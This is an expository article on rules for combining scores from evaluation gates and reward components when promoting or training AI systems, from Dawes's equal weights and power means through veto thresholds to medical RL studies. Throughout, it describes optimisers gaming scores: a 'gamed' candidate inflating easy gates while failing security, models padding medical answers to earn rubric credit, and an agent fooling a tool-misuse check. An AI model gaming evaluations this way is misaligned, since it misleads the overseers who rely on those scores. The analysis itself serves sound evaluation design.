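Designers often doubt that they can choose weights well enough for an average to work. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that weights need not be exact. He compared human judges with weighted sums, including sums with equal weights. The figures below are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes. Regression fits its weights to past cases, and its figures come from tests on new cases.

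| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three tasks and beat regression in two. Even random weights with the right signs did better than the judges on average. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) recounts how a formula with only two variables, a couple's rate of sex minus their rate of arguments, separated happy couples from unhappy ones. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often.

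Dawes explains that small changes in weights barely change the ranking. If x and y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, x + 2y and 2x + y still have a correlation of 0.80. His results require that the variables be on comparable scales and that each relate to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. He also warns that regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per variable before it outperforms equal weights, and few developers have that many promotion decisions with known outcomes.

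Dawes studied prediction tasks, in which several imperfect signs pointed to one outcome. Such signs are more like repeated measurements of one quality than separate requirements. He compared weighted sums with intuition and with better-fitted sums, but never with a minimum. His evidence is a good reason not to worry about small differences in weights, but a much weaker reason to let high style scores make up for a security hole.

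### When someone is inflating the scores

Defenders of the minimum can reply that all these arguments depend on the scores being accurate. If scores are faked, the argument from value theory shows only what the designer should want. A developer who would accept less security for more speed wants real speed, and a faked speed score doesn't give her any, whatever weights are used.

Swing weights can even make gaming easier. In the earlier example, suppose the designer rescales each observed range to run from 0 to 1, setting scores below the range to 0 and scores above it to 1. With swing weights of 5/6 and 1/6, which are correct for these scales, the honest candidate gets 0.63 and the gamed one 0.83. A security score of 0.10 lowers the total no more than one of 0.95 does, because no earlier candidate had been so insecure. For options that arrive one at a time, the Department for Communities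 and Local Government suggests using fixed scales whose zero is the lowest acceptable level and rejecting any option that falls below it.

Gaming also weakens the statistical case for the average. Inflation pushes every affected score up, so it does not cancel out as random errors do. Faking an extra 0.8 on three of four gates raises the average by 0.6, and adding more gates does not help if the optimiser can fake those too. But the minimum's downward bias remains, because honest candidates still have noisy scores when others cheat. A designer who uses the minimum to defend against gaming will therefore still wrongly reject some honest candidates.

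The minimum ignores every score except the lowest. The ignored scores may be less informative when gates can be gamed, since a 0.9 may be fake. But an honest candidate still gets no credit for a real improvement on two gates if neither is its lowest.

Dawes's findings are the least likely to carry over. He notes that different weightings agree closely as long as the variables are not negatively correlated. An optimiser that neglects a hard gate to work on easy ones creates a negative correlation, and the choice of weights then matters a great deal. For x and y with equal variance, the correlation between x + 2y and 2x + y is 0.80 when x and y are uncorrelated, 0.50 when their correlation is −0.5, and zero when it is −0.8.

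Another study in Dawes's review shows how a good formula can fail under optimisation. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. Although the three qualities interact, their simple sum had a correlation of 0.97 with this value. But if each quality runs from 0 to 1, an ellipse with 1, 0 and 0 has a sum of 1 and a value of 0, while one with 0.3 on all three has a lower sum, 0.9, and a higher value, 0.27. Such exceptions hardly affect a correlation across ordinary cases, but an optimiser may search until it finds one.

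When criteria fail the independence test, the manual recommends rejecting every option below a minimum acceptable level and allowing trade-offs only among the rest. This usually restores preferential independence, because no remaining option has a failure that makes its other qualities irrelevant. The manual adds that minimum levels should be justified independently, for example by a safety standard, because levels chosen after seeing the options' scores can bias the result.

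## Rules that allow some offsetting but not all

The manual's advice is to set a floor on each criterion and allow trade-offs above it. This is one of many rules between the average and the minimum. These rules penalize a shortfall more heavily as it grows, either gradually or with a jump at some threshold.

### Power means

The power mean has a single adjustable number, the exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

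With p = 1, the power mean is the average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) includes a proof that lowering the exponent never raises the result, though the paper uses power means in a training algorithm for language models, not to combine gates. Lowering the exponent usually reduces the result most when the scores are uneven, as it does for the two candidates in the running example.

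| Exponent | Honest candidate | Gamed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.747 | 0.557 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.747 | 0.307 |
| −5 | 0.746 | 0.132 |
| Minimum | 0.720 | 0.100 |

The ranking flips at an exponent of about 0.88, and the gamed candidate drops below the threshold of 0.70 at about 0.6. So a rule close to the average is enough here, and it barely lowers the honest candidate's score. Noise also lowers the result only slightly. In the earlier example, with four true scores of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the geometric mean is typically about 0.005 too low, while the minimum is about 0.10 too low.

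The example with four gates is a favourable one, though. The next table gives the lowest score a candidate can get on one gate and still reach 0.70 if it scores 1 on all the others.

| Exponent | 4 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| −5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

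With ten gates, a candidate that scores 0.05 on security and 1 on everything else has a geometric mean of 0.74. But a single zero can collapse a multiplicative score to zero, as *PEJWAK* (2026) points out in a comparison of aggregation methods, and the same happens with every power mean whose exponent is 0 or below. The geometric mean of many gates therefore gives 0 to a candidate if one test crashes and returns 0, but can still give a high score to a candidate that gets only 0.05 on something essential.

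### The Human Development Index

A power mean also implies exchange rates between gates that change with the scores. With equal weights, a small gain on gate i is worth (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain on gate j. For the gamed candidate under the geometric mean, an extra 0.01 on gate 4 is worth about ten times as much as an extra 0.01 on gate 1. Giving more value to gains on the weaker gate can go wrong, as a well-known case shows, even though it sounds like what a designer would want.

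The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index rates countries on life expectancy (L), schooling (S) and income (Y), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the average of the three scores, (L + S + Y)/3. Since then it has been their geometric mean, L^⅓ × S^⅓ × Y^⅓. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) sets out both formulas. The UNDP made the change to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes.

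*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculates the value of an extra year of life expectancy implied by the index's new formula, a geometric mean. That value was $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country covered, and about $9,000 in the richest. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's index. The value of a year was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in Zimbabwe, although average income was only 460 times higher. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

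The exchange-rate formula explains the Zimbabwean figure. Income there was barely above the bottom of the scale, so the income score was close to zero and any gain in it counted heavily. The index therefore gave longevity and everything else little value relative to income. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

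Suppose a program accepts any change that raises the geometric mean of an agent's gate scores, and the agent scores 0.02 for running cost and 0.90 for security. The product of the two scores is 0.018, and it is still 0.018 if the cost score rises to 0.03 and the security score falls to 0.60. The program would therefore accept the loss of a third of the security score if the cost score rose by slightly more than 0.01. A very low score on an unimportant gate thus weakens the protection of the important ones.

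Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, argued that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that it was wrong even to calculate them. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that trade-offs evidently did matter, since Rodriguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant ones. Ravallion is right that they matter, because any formula that turns several scores into one implies a rate of exchange between them, whether or not its designers meant it to. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that an alternative index Ravallion proposed had more sensible trade-offs but less sensible country rankings. A designer should therefore check both a formula's trade-offs and its rankings, by computing what 0.01 on each gate is worth at the lowest scores that occur in practice, and by ranking some candidates whose quality is already known.

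### Weights that follow rank

Ronald Yager proposed the ordered weighted average in 1988. It attaches weights to positions in the ranking of scores instead of to particular gates. The program sorts a candidate's scores from highest, s₍₁₎, to lowest, s₍ₙ₎, and computes

w₁s₍₁₎ + w₂s₍₂₎ + … + wₙs₍ₙ₎.

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, applied from the highest score to the lowest, the honest candidate scores 0.738 and the gamed one 0.631.

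A candidate with a zero on any gate can score at most 1 − wₙ, where wₙ is the last weight. A zero on any gate therefore blocks promotion if wₙ exceeds 1 − t, where t is the promotion threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, wₙ must exceed 0.30. An ordinary weighted average could block promotion this way for at most three gates at that threshold. However, the rule treats all gates alike, so the designer cannot make security count more than style.

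Gilda and Gilda, who want evaluators to declare which rule they use, summarise how far it leans towards the lowest score in a pessimism parameter,

ρ = 1 − ((n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁)/(n − 1),

which is 1 for the minimum and 0 for the maximum. They regard intermediate values as defensible for routine evaluation. The choice can matter for a single model's standing. On a second Stanford leaderboard, which covers 22 models and five tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fifth place by average to twelfth by minimum because it scored 0.28 on a mathematics test.

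Declaring ρ is a good idea but not enough, because very different rules share the value of 0.5 that Gilda and Gilda give for the average.

| Weights, from highest score to lowest | ρ | Honest | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.985 |

The last rule drops the highest and lowest scores, as some sports do with judges' scores. This protects a good candidate from a single faulty score, but it also hides a single real failure. An evaluator should publish all the weights.

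The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of gates as well as to each single gate. Marichal (2000), in *Behavioral analysis of aggregation in multicriteria decision aid*, illustrates it with students' marks out of 20 in statistics, probability and algebra. Statistics and probability each have a weight of 0.35, but they overlap, so the pair has only 0.50. Statistics and algebra together have 0.80. Suppose a student gets 19 in statistics, 15 in probability and 18 in algebra. The student receives 15 points for reaching 15 in all three subjects, 3 × 0.80 for going from 15 to 18 in statistics and algebra, and 1 × 0.35 for the last point in statistics. The total is 17.75. Marichal also defines a veto index for each criterion. It equals 1 if the total can never exceed the score on that criterion, and 0.5 for every criterion in an equally weighted average. In the example it is 0.575 for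 algebra and 0.437 for each of the other two.

This could suit a set of gates like Ganesan's, where two of the four measure nearly the same thing. But the number of group weights roughly doubles with every added gate. Ten gates need 1,022 weights, and few designers could justify that many.

### Veto thresholds in pairwise comparison

Another tradition compares options in pairs instead of giving each a total score. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, traces it to France in the late 1960s, when analysts had trouble applying value functions to practical problems. Its best-known methods are the ELECTRE family, developed by Bernard Roy. They suit promotion decisions that compare a candidate with the version already in use.

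In the simplest version, the candidate outranks the current version, meaning that it counts as at least as good overall, if two conditions hold:

- Concordance: the gates on which the candidate scores at least as high carry a large enough share of the total weight.
- Non-discordance: on no gate does the candidate trail by more than that gate's veto threshold.

*The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* (Roy, 1991) suggests requiring a share between three fifths and four fifths of the total gate weight. Suppose the honest candidate is the current version, the four gates have equal weight, the required share is 0.60 and every veto threshold is 0.30. The gamed candidate wins on three gates, so its share of 0.75 is high enough. But it trails by 0.64 on gate 4, which exceeds the veto threshold, so the rule blocks it.

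Here a candidate that wins on a gate earns that gate's full weight, whether it wins by 0.01 or by 0.50. Inflating a winning score therefore gains nothing, but faking a narrow win still earns the full weight. Ganesan's limit of 0.03 on any fall in performance is in effect a veto threshold without a concordance condition.

A fixed veto threshold makes a very small difference in scores decisive. A later version, ELECTRE III, softens this by giving each gate a discordance index d, which is 0 up to a tolerated deficit and then rises linearly to 1 at the veto threshold. The credibility of the claim that the candidate is at least as good starts at the concordance share c and is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − c) for each gate whose d exceeds c. Suppose the candidate wins on three of four gates, so that c is 0.75, and the fourth has a tolerated deficit of 0.10 and a veto threshold of 0.50. A deficit of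 0.40 leaves the credibility at 0.75, because d does not yet exceed c. The credibility then falls to 0.60 at a deficit of 0.42, 0.30 at 0.46 and zero at 0.50.

The main weakness is that pairwise verdicts may not produce a ranking. In the example above, the honest candidate does not outrank the gamed one either, because it wins on only one gate in four. The two are then incomparable, so the program needs a default, such as keeping the current version. Verdicts can also form a cycle. This can happen with three versions and three equally weighted gates, using the same share and veto threshold as before.

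| Version | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

B beats A on two gates, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. No deficit exceeds 0.20, so there is no veto. An agent that keeps replacing its current version could go from A to B to C and back to A, and the program would approve every step.

Roy concedes that the thresholds are partly arbitrary but adds that a threshold of zero is arbitrary too and often harder to defend. He recommends giving each threshold a plausible range and checking whether the conclusion holds across that range.

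### Additive scores with a veto

Other researchers have added vetoes to the weighted sum itself, as in *Additive-Veto Models for Choice and Ranking Multicriteria Decision Problems* (de Almeida, 2013). Palha, de Almeida and colleagues (2019), in *Sorting Subcontractors' Activities in Construction Projects with a Novel Additive-Veto Sorting Approach*, give the formula. Each criterion has a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and a factor z that is 0 at or below l, 1 at or above u and (s − l)/(u − l) in between. The final value is the weighted sum of the scores multiplied by the weighted sum of these factors:

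(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) × (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ).

With thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60 on four equally weighted gates, the honest candidate's score stays at 0.7475, and the gamed candidate's score drops to 0.765 × 0.75 = 0.574.

This formula's "veto" is weaker than the name suggests, because the penalty for failing a gate is limited to that gate's weight. A candidate that scores 0 on one of twenty equally weighted gates and 1 on the rest gets 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes comfortably.

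Jiménez-Martín, Sabio and Mateos (2015), in *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT*, use a stricter version that multiplies the total by 0 if any score falls in its veto range, whatever its weight. A second, milder range only reduces the credit for that criterion. They imagine a couple buying a home, one of whom rules out anything under 40 square metres and the other anything under 60. If only the first person's limit is binding, a home of 38 square metres scores zero overall, and one of 50 gets half the usual credit for its size. Multiplying by 0 is the safer formula for gates that check something essential.

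Palha and colleagues developed their model to sort subcontracted work on a $70 million brewery in Brazil. One option in the model is to move work down a class, rather than exclude it, when its total is high but one score is far below the level for its class. A promotion program could similarly send a candidate with one doubtful score to a limited release.

### Eligibility first, ranking second

The two-stage rule puts the manual's advice into practice. Hard gates decide which candidates are eligible, and a weighted score ranks those that remain.

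Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies this idea to software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual measure is the share of characters the software gets wrong, which treats a wrong letter in a paragraph like misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Lonkar keeps aggregate scores but adds separate limits on errors in critical fields such as amounts, signs and account identifiers. The upper end of the software's estimated error rate, not the observed rate, has to fall within each limit. This is strict, because even 300 independent tests without an error are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of about 1%. Lonkar also requires the limits to be set before anyone sees the results. Lonkar has not tested this proposed framework on real systems.

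This rule can reject good candidates much less often than the minimum rule does. Take the earlier candidate with a true score of 0.75 on four noisy gates. Suppose that only gate 4 is essential, with a floor of 0.60, and that the average must reach 0.70. Noise pushes gate 4 below its floor 7% of the time and the average below its threshold 16% of the time, so this rule rejects the candidate at most 23% of the time, compared with 77% for the minimum rule. The gamed candidate still fails, because its score of 0.10 on gate 4 is far below the floor.

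This result depends on putting the floor on the right gate. If the designer had put it on gate 1 instead, the gamed candidate would have passed. The floor also has to be a score the designer would accept, because optimisation tends to leave a candidate's score at the floor. In the example where the gates took 1, 1 and 8 units of effort, meeting a floor of 0.5 on the third gate would take 4 units. The next 2 units would go to the two easy gates, leaving the third at 0.5.

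A capped score does much the same with a single number. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes the ProofAgent Index, which rates AI agents from 0 to 100 on observed behaviour, the quality of the instructions and information they work with, compliance with rules, and governance. The index is a weighted geometric mean of the four ratings. Any hard block, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or a breach of the agent's tool limits, caps the score just below the threshold for release with caveats. Missing evidence also triggers a cap, so a team cannot improve its result by leaving out a test.

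Bousetouane includes the cap because the geometric mean limits offsetting but does not prevent it. For example, an agent with ratings of 100, 100, 100 and 25 has a geometric mean of 71. The index also replaces any rating near zero with a small positive number so that the logarithm exists, and the choice of that number determines how much a zero lowers the mean. With three ratings of 100 and one of 0, the mean is 32 if the substitute is 1, and 10 if it is 0.01.

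In Bousetouane's own tests in healthcare and finance, the index separated riskier agents from safer ones. But the cap applies only when a check detects a failure, so an agent that fools the check for tool misuse keeps its uncapped score.

### Combining rewards in training

The rules so far are for scoring finished candidates. In training, the combined score is also the reward, and developers have looked for formulas that concentrate the reward on weak points.

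Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They define a response as good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The reward models were trained on pairwise preferences, so the difference between two rewards gives this probability through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability and add up the results:

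u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙʳᵉᶠ).

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, u is the log-probability that a response is good on every property if the judgments on the properties are independent for that response. u also ranks responses exactly as the geometric mean of the probabilities does.

In their example, one response has a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of two properties, and another has 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The two responses' raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 (0.81 divided by 0.45). This calculation assumes that the judgments on the two properties are independent, which is a strong assumption in general but hardly matters here. However the judgments are related, the balanced response has a probability of at least 0.80 of being good on both properties,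 and the other has at most 0.45.

The formula limits how much a strength can offset a weakness. Raising a property from the reference level, where the probability is 0.5, to certainty adds only 0.69 to the total, while a bad failure can subtract any amount. The reference level therefore acts as a threshold. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues set it using variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards.

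They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each kind of sum. The transformed sum gave better results however strongly they penalised drift from the original model, whereas the plain sum usually reduced either helpfulness or harmlessness. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the combination rule, because the transformation also helped when they trained on a single reward.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, start with the minimum and soften it. They consider agents with many objectives, each scored relative to doing nothing, which scores 0. With dozens of objectives, almost every action makes at least one of them slightly worse, so an agent that maximises its lowest score would usually do nothing. A promotion program that did the equivalent would keep the current version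 forever.

Their most successful formula transforms each value x before adding them up:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

One such rule gives each further unit of gain on an objective less weight and each further unit of loss more weight. Suppose an action improves nine objectives by 3 each and worsens a tenth. If the loss is 0.1, the total is about 12.4 and the agent acts. If the loss is 5, the total is about −135 and the agent doesn't act, although a plain sum would be 22. The total reaches zero at a loss of about 2.6.

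Smith and colleagues tested several such formulas in four small grid worlds, where an agent might have to deliver bottles without dropping them or reach a goal without leaving doors open. Agents using the formula above learned faster than those using an earlier form of the two-stage rule, which first secures a set level of safety and then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues prefer a smooth formula partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance.

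With a smooth formula, the designer still makes that judgment when choosing the units. Under this formula, a loss of 0.5 counts as 0.65. Recorded in units a tenth of the size, the same loss becomes 5 and counts as 147, while the value of an equal gain rises only from 0.41 to 1.79. Because of this problem, Smith and colleagues repeated each experiment with the rewards for performance and for safety scaled up and down by factors of 10 and 100.

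## Does the scoring rule change what an optimiser learns?

The PaLM 2 experiment could not isolate the effect of the combination rule. A clinical study from September 2026 comes closer, because it kept the criteria and the training algorithm fixed and changed only the method of turning the judge's verdicts into a reward.

### The same medical criteria, summed and grouped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two small language models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters) to answer medical questions. Each training question had a rubric of about 30 criteria. In the standard version, a judge model checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

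The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and is what published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. A judge model that had not supplied the training rewards scored both out of 100. The results below are for the smaller model.

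| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Full method: groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model learned to write answers about four times as long, in which the important advice was hard to find. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The model trained with the full method replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

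Grouping the criteria, without changing a word of them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage slightly. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. (For a criterion that describes a fault, qᵢ is 1 if the answer avoids the fault.) The score gₖ of group k is the product of the qᵢ in that group, and the reward is

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_Kg_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K),

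where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. A product of zeros and ones equals their minimum, so this reward is a weighted average of minimums. It belongs with the rules between the average and the minimum: offsetting is impossible within a group but still possible between groups.

Grouping changes how much a single criterion is worth. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, which an answer meets independently of one another. If the answer meets each of the other three with probability 0.9, raising its chance of meeting the fourth is worth almost three times as much as under the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it is worth half as much, and at 0.2 only 3% as much. The model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion in a group that it otherwise fails.

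In the full method, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, however good the rest of the answer is. One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, covering recognition of an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. None of the original criteria forbade burying urgent advice or recommending a needless test, so a rule that only combined their scores could not penalise either.

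Before training the model, the researchers also checked the incentives. They edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

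A harmless paraphrase moved each reward by about 1 point, so only larger changes are meaningful. Under the sum, an answer could drop its key advice, mention one more item and score higher. Grouping removed the reward for the extra mention but did not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. A likely reason is that many groups were already failing, and a group that scores zero can't score any lower. A strict rule protects an essential element only in answers that would otherwise pass.

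### Length, drift, weights and missing criteria

Excessive length, the most obvious alternative explanation, does not seem to fully explain the low appropriateness score. When the researchers halved the length limit and trained on the sum again, answers were 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs drift from the original model's. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.

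| β | Summed: coverage | Summed: appropriateness | Full method: coverage | Full method: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

With the sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The full method with β at 0.01 did better than either remedy alone, because it kept almost half the gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. At the strongest penalty, the choice of rule made less difference. The gap was 4.3 points, less than the 5 the researchers had predicted.

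Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and gave needless tests a negative weight. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, slightly lower than with the original sum. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem implies that suitable weights may exist, and one failed attempt does not rule them out. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If all the weights started equal, the new weights would have given these criteria about 38% of the total, leaving most of the points available elsewhere.

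The training data do not explain the harm from optimising the summed score either. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate example answers from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage matched that of the full method.

One further result complicates the case against the sum, because it shows that a missing gate accounted for about as much of the damage as the aggregation rule did. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the criteria still summed, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost the same as grouping achieved. With the full method, it rose to 43.1. The researchers reasonably don't count the new criterion as part of their method, because it tests nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria.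 It had as much weight as an average group in the full method, and it was crude, since the judge marked it as failed far more often when an edit added surplus detail than when one removed the key sentence.

All these scores depend on judge models. On a separate test, the main judge agreed with doctors' labels nearly as well as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), though it did worse on complex answers. A second judge from another company gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. This second judge put simple grouping slightly ahead of the full method, so the evidence that grouping helps is stronger than the evidence that the rewriting does.

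### Partial credit did as well

If the reward's strictness caused its effect, softer versions should have done worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes two. In one, the judge scored each rewritten group from 0 to 3 instead of giving it a pass or fail. In the other, the judge read the original list and gave the whole answer one score from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
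| Full method, pass or fail per group | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Partial credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall mark for the original list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| One pass or fail for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The four rewards score almost the same on appropriateness. With the larger model, the overall mark did slightly better than the full method (47.6 against 45.8, with 29.5 for the sum). A judge who gives an overall mark can let strengths make up for weaknesses, so forbidding that cannot explain the improvement. The researchers draw the same conclusion and do not claim that hard conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful rewards gives each criterion a fixed weight.

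None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. Group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and answers under the full method were over three times as long as the untrained model's. In a repeat of the experiment, training on the sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Under the full method, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but had fallen to 35.3 by the end.

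The untrained model had an advantage on this measure because its cautious answers contained few mistakes, though they left out most of what the rubrics asked for. When two judges compared answers without seeing the rubrics, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum. They disagreed about whether the full method had improved on the untrained model.

The results differed for other subjects. The next table shows the change in appropriateness from the untrained model, this time measured with four criteria that apply to any subject.

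| Subject | Criteria summed | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under the summed reward, and the researchers have no settled explanation. In science, grouping the criteria word for word recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for the full method. Many science criteria require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy, and can't be satisfied by mentioning a term, so grouping had less easy credit to remove. The science answers also may not have got worse under the sum, because one judge preferred them to the untrained model's in almost every comparison, while another strongly preferred the untrained model's. A summed reward seems to do most harm where some criteria are much easier to satisfy than others and the easy ones matter least.

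### Strict rewards and tied answers

Under the clinical study's all-or-nothing reward, the model learned nothing from about two thirds of the questions, which may be why coverage came out lower. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, eight in this study, and then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer got a single pass or fail for everything, so when all eight passed or all eight failed, none was above average and the model learned nothing from that question.

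When a model is rewarded only for meeting every criterion, an attempt that meets 19 of 20 gets no more reward than one that meets none. Adding criteria quickly makes rewarded attempts rare. If a model meets each criterion independently with probability 0.8, it meets all of ten criteria about 11% of the time, and eight attempts all fail about 40% of the time. With twenty criteria, all eight fail about 91% of the time.

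*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) distinguishes the same two rules, all-or-nothing and the share of constraints satisfied, and says that reducing a rubric to one number per answer often produces sparse rewards. Ties can also occur when criteria are counted separately. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that turning each graded judgment into a pass or fail before counting produces many ties, and that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence.

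The benefits of a strict rule can still outweigh the harm from ties. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares three rewards for training a model to follow detailed instructions. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two gave 55.7. The developers suggest that the strict reward made the model aim to meet every criterion, and that the fractional reward may have been noisier because of mistaken verdicts on single criteria. The benchmark also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the strict reward matched the final test. This is good evidence for training on the rule that will be used for the final decision, if the strict rule is right for the task.

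### Sums and minimums over steps of reasoning

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared adding up the step scores within a single answer with taking their minimum. They trained models to solve mathematics problems using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training then requires estimating how much each step contributed to the result, which is called credit assignment.

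In the usual sum-form, the credit for step t is the total of the scores from that step onwards, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ, though later scores may count for less. In the min-form, which Cheng and colleagues call PURE, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and the steps after it get 0. The table applies both forms to an invented solution with two planning steps, a wrong calculation and a conclusion based on that calculation.

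| Step | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2. Planning | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 3. Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4. Conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum-form rewards the first planning step even though the solution failed. In the experiments, models trained with it learned to plan at length without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the original model's 39.5. With the min-form, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3.

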